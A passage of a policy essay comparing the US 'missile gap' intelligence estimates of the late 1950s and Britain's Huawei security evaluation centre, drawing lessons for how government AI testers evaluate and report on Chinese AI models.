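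The economists won, partly because events made the bomber estimate easier to give up. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American estimators could now keep believing that Moscow wanted a large force aimed at the United States, but assume that it would consist of missiles instead of bombers. In November they projected that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan found no solid evidence for the figure, which was the same as the old bomber estimate. CIA analysts later worked out that the Soviet Union had 38 launchers in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963, so the projection was more than five times too high.

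### Estimates and budgets

The Air Force and the CIA both accepted the 1957 figure. The agencies' estimates began to diverge around the end of 1959, as the CIA estimator Howard Stoertz recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986). They still issued joint National Intelligence Estimates, but an agency that disagreed could put its own figures in a footnote. The table shows how many Soviet ICBMs they expected, mostly counting those ready on launchers.

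| Estimate issued | For the middle of | Majority or CIA | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 | 4 |
| February 1960 | 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | no separate figure | 91 |
| August 1960 | 1961 | between the other two | about 200 | about 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | 1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
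| June 1961 | 1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |

*Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, declassified and published by the Office of the Historian, gives the February 1960 figures. In a footnote, the Air Force projected 880 launchers by mid-1964. A later American estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, put the number for that date at 205 to 235.

The services' estimates matched their budget interests. The Air Force operated America's bombers and ICBMs, and a large Soviet force justified a large American one. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, and their intelligence offices reached much lower figures from the same data. In a secret history of the dispute written in the early 1970s, the CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and judged that these served the short-term interests of the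 individual services.

The Army and the Navy had as selfish a motive as the Air Force, but their estimates were closest to the truth. Kaplan writes that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took their figures seriously, partly because the motive was so obvious. Naval intelligence also had a poor record, since its chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Discounting every estimate from an interested party would have meant rejecting the best one. Budget interests also don't explain the State Department's estimate. The department had no weapons to buy, but in June 1961 it expected 75 to 125 launchers, more than the majority did.

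In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, the contractor that made America's Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington, a Democrat who hoped to run for president, took him to see Allen Dulles, the CIA's director. Dulles asked an Air Force colonel to investigate, and the colonel found only the six ICBM tests the CIA had counted. Lanphier's sources may well have included tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier objected that six tests were far too few for a country about to deploy hundreds of missiles, because Convair needed at least 20 before it could call a missile reliable. The low number of tests did conflict with the CIA's projection of Soviet deployment. Lanphier took this as proof that the CIA had missed tests, while the CIA slowly came to accept that its projection was wrong.

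### Analysts with no missiles to buy

Budget interests explain the agencies' disagreement better than they explain why nearly all their estimates were too high. The CIA had no missile programme to defend, yet it accepted an estimate of 500 Soviet missiles in 1957.

Part of the trouble was the method. The estimators knew little about what the Soviet Union had built, so in February 1960 they worked partly from what its planners would need for a successful attack on American bomber bases. This calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions. Suppose a planner wants a nearly 90 percent chance that at least one missile gets through to each base. If each missile has a 50 percent chance, he needs three, because 1 − 0.5³ is 87.5 percent. If each has a 65 percent chance, he needs only two, because 1 − 0.35² is about 88 percent. The estimated Soviet force then shrinks by a third without any new evidence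 of how many missiles exist. In the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the estimators assumed reliability of 50 to 60 percent for mid-1960 and 65 to 75 percent for 1963, and warned that these were only working assumptions.

They also had to guess at Soviet aims. Most agencies thought Moscow wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and, if war seemed imminent, to strike first. The Air Force thought Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority" and would keep building. Neither the Air Force nor the other agencies had much evidence about Soviet intentions, and the Air Force's assumption of a larger aim led it to forecast a larger force.

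Historians partly excuse the estimators. David (2020), in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target*, says that American intelligence missed nearly every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, including the first ICBM tests. Foreigners could not travel freely in the Soviet Union, and the CIA had no well-placed spies in the missile programme for most of the 1950s. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed that his country had begun mass production of ICBMs, and that June CIA analysts accepted this as fact. In fact, the first Soviet ICBM was a clumsy weapon whose fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and Moscow decided to deploy very few. But it kept testing the missile, and the Americans reasonably took the tests as preparation for deployment. Bird and Bird call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous".

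Caution also raised the estimates. According to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, estimators sometimes leaned towards the most plausible worst case because underestimating the Soviet Union could end in defeat. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and estimated the ICBM force more accurately. But they did worse on shorter-range missiles and made different assumptions from the Americans, so their success on ICBMs may have been partly luck.

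Wohlstetter (1974) disputes the claim that American agencies habitually overestimated the Soviet Union. He argues that after the missile gap they underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer than the three years or so in which they had overestimated them. He had a stake in the debate, because in the 1950s he had written influential warnings at RAND, an Air Force-funded research corporation, that Soviet missiles could destroy America's bombers on the ground. If he is right, a fixed tendency to exaggerate cannot explain the record. Estimators may instead have overcorrected after the embarrassment of the missile gap.

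Threat inflation means going beyond what a disinterested analyst would conclude, so it is hard to prove for 1957, when almost nobody knew anything. The Air Force is harder to excuse for raising its mid-1963 projection from 640 to 700 in August 1960, after the agencies had spent months searching for launch sites and confirmed none beyond the test range.

### Who saw the dissents

Because dissent was recorded, readers could see the range of estimates and which agency held each one. Historians can also score each agency, as the table does, which a compromise figure would have made impossible. Agencies could dissent because more than one of them had the data. During the bomber dispute, the CIA's economists had needed a roundabout route to get it. After the agencies resolved the bomber and missile questions, the government widened the CIA's authority to analyse military matters, so that the service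 with the most to gain was no longer the only one doing the analysis.

But the footnotes were secret, so they helped only people who received the full document. Symington and most other Senate Democrats heard only the Air Force's figures. When Dulles or President Eisenhower told them that there would be no gap, they concluded that the administration was deluded or dishonest. Leaks to the press were also selective. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* treats the episode as an example of how election politics can distort threat assessments.

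RAND's analysts made a subtler mistake by underestimating how uncertain the forecasts were. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the joint estimates to contractors, and RAND got its figures from the Air Force. The analysts knew that any forecast might be wrong, so they tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. They thought this was a generous allowance for error because they did not know that some agencies expected about 50.

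Eisenhower had an aide trace what had become of the bomber gap, and learned how many of its assumptions had proved false. That made him readier to resist the alarm about missiles. A published record of how earlier forecasts turned out would likewise make readers readier to resist alarm over AI testers' estimates of how far one country's models lag another's.

### Proving that the missiles were not there

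In January 1960 senators questioned Dulles harshly about the lower estimates. He ordered the agencies to re-examine the evidence, and a joint committee required each of them to share its evidence on every suspected launch site. The Air Force had a long list of such sites, which it had used in a briefing without sharing the data behind it. The committee's chairman, an Air Force officer, formally asked his own service for that data. By April the committee had reviewed about 95 locations. It confirmed one, the test range, and classed four others as possible.

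The Americans could not yet tell whether the Soviet Union lacked the missiles or spy planes had just not found them. Proctor and his colleagues asked American contractors how much construction a missile force would need, and estimated that 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be difficult to hide. The Air Force answered that American spy planes had not covered enough of the Soviet Union. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down one of these planes, a U-2, and the flights over their territory ended.

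To show that the Soviet Union had few missiles, the Americans had to look at every place where missiles might be, and satellites could cover enough ground to do this. The sites had to be near railways, which narrowed the search. The first fully successful satellite mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights together, though they were much less sharp. Over the next year the photographs showed that most suspected sites were something else or had barely been started. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that Khrushchev was bluffing. On 21 September 1961 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, and by then the United States was well ahead.

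Some officers in the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, would not have accepted any photograph. Kaplan describes their belief that the Russians were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The Air Force also dissented from the September estimate, insisting that Moscow would still deploy more of the clumsy first missile. No amount of looking can disprove a claim that the danger lies wherever one hasn't looked, and the House committees' warning about Chinese AI models has the same weakness.

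An AI tester who downloads a rival's open-weight model starts much better informed than the analysts who estimated Soviet missile numbers in 1957, because he has the model on his machine. But the satellites that later settled the question had a limited length of Soviet railway to search, and there is no complete list of the instructions that might make a model misbehave, so he cannot finish his search as they did.

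### A laboratory that Huawei paid for

British phone companies began buying Huawei's network equipment in the 2000s, and officials worried that the Chinese state might use it to spy on Britain or disrupt its networks. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) under an arrangement with the British government. The centre, in Banbury, Oxfordshire, belongs to a company that Huawei indirectly owns, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). Huawei paid for the centre, whose staff held British security clearances and examined Huawei's products and source code for weaknesses.

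In 2014 the government set up a board to oversee the centre. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, later chaired it, and its members included Huawei executives, government officials and representatives of phone companies. The board reported annually to the prime minister's National Security Adviser on whether the centre's work had reduced the risks enough. An accounting firm also audited whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. In 2020 Ernst & Young found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

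On paper, this resembles the FAA's arrangement with Boeing. But Huawei could not choose a friendlier laboratory, as a European carmaker could, and the officials who oversaw the centre were suspicious of the company from the start. Britain also had no large maker of mobile-network equipment whose sales the findings could help or hurt.

### What the board found

At first the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied. In its second annual report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), it told the National Security Adviser that the centre had "sufficiently mitigated" any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks. It reached the same conclusion in 2017.

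The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* (2018) offered only "limited assurance". The board presented this as a sign that its oversight was working, since it had exposed the problems. The argument is plausible, but it also suits the board. It does not show whether the problems were new or the centre had missed them in earlier years.

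The 2019 report went further, finding "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. The law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) quotes this finding and adds that officials did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. According to Telecoms Tech News (2019), Huawei had made "no material progress" on the previous year's complaints, and this was the first report since the United States had stepped up its pressure for a ban. The downgrade to limited assurance had come the year before, so that increase in pressure cannot explain it.

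Both Huawei and its critics could use the report. Huawei (2019) announced that the report confirmed its equipment had no "backdoors", or hidden ways in. Officials had said only that they did not blame the Chinese state for the defects they had found. Huawei claimed more than the centre could have shown, because a backdoor can look like an ordinary programming error, and an ordinary error can let in a foreign intelligence service just as well. American officials got detailed support for their warnings, but no evidence that Beijing had planted anything.

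The next report, which covered 2019, was no less critical. *UK Spooks Found Huawei Network Flaw with ‘National Significance’*, from the industry news site Commsrisk, describes a flaw so serious that British phone companies had to take extraordinary action before anyone could exploit it. The board agreed unanimously that Huawei had not dealt adequately with earlier concerns. Because Huawei executives sat on the board, this is stronger evidence than the same conclusion from a government agency would be. The executives may have accepted it partly because a reputation for bad engineering hurts the company less than an accusation of espionage.

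The centre reported only on Huawei, and Britain published no comparable reports on the company's European competitors, Ericsson and Nokia. Readers could learn that Huawei fell short of good engineering practice, but not whether it was worse than the companies that would replace it. CAISI's reports on Chinese models usually allow such a comparison.

### The ban of 2020

The British government already had the findings of 2018 and 2019 when it decided, in January 2020, to let Huawei stay in the country's 5G networks. It barred the company from the most sensitive parts and limited it to 35 percent of the rest. In May the US Commerce Department required chipmakers anywhere to get a licence before using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. In July the British government reversed its decision, banning phone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020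 and requiring them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

The official reason was technical. Huawei would have to redesign its products around substitute components, and the NCSC said it could no longer be confident of assessing the new versions. The centre's evidence probably made this argument more persuasive. Its examiners had struggled for years to vouch for Huawei's established products, even with access to the source code, so they were unlikely to be able to vouch for hurried replacements.

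Ministers already knew about the defects in January 2020, when they accepted a limited role for Huawei, and Washington had been pressing for a ban since well before then, so neither the defects nor American lobbying alone explains the ban. The sanctions were new, and they gave Britain a security reason to exclude Huawei that had little to do with the centre's findings. Ministers under pressure from Washington and their own party may have been glad to have that reason. The centre's findings shaped the limits set in January, but the sanctions made them out of date in July by changing the products that the centre was supposed to test.

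The board's conclusions never amounted to a case for a ban. BetaNews (2019) noted that the board's 2019 report stopped short of calling for one. The next report came out after the July decision, and Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* summarises it as finding the risks manageable. These conclusions are compatible with the July decision, because the board was judging equipment from 2019 while ministers were deciding about equipment that Huawei had yet to design.

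### Agreement, separation and publication

The British board issued a single agreed text, while the American estimators printed their disagreements in footnotes. The unanimous verdict on Huawei is impressive because the board's members had opposed interests, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone softened the wording, and they cannot tell with the joint report on Kimi K3 either. AI institutes that write joint reports could use footnotes as the American estimators did. If the American and British institutes disagreed about how far a Chinese model lagged, each could print its own figure and its reason. The footnotes would have to be public, or readers, like RAND, would not see the disagreements.

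The British board kept its findings apart from policy, which let it report that Huawei's defects were serious without blaming China for them, although some of its readers wanted grounds for a ban. The US Air Force had no such separation in the 1950s, because it both estimated the Soviet threat and bought the weapons to meet it. CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek release was closer to the Air Force's position than to the Huawei board's, because Lutnick's advice against foreign AI appeared above the test results.

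The centre's independence from Huawei did not give the board control over whether its findings were published. Auditors checked that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters, but did not check its independence from ministers. In 2021 the board still reported "no overall improvement" in Huawei's software engineering and security over three years, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*. The annual reports then stopped appearing. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing The Telegraph, attributes the decision not to publish to Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary. The government did not comment, and it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the reports, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*.
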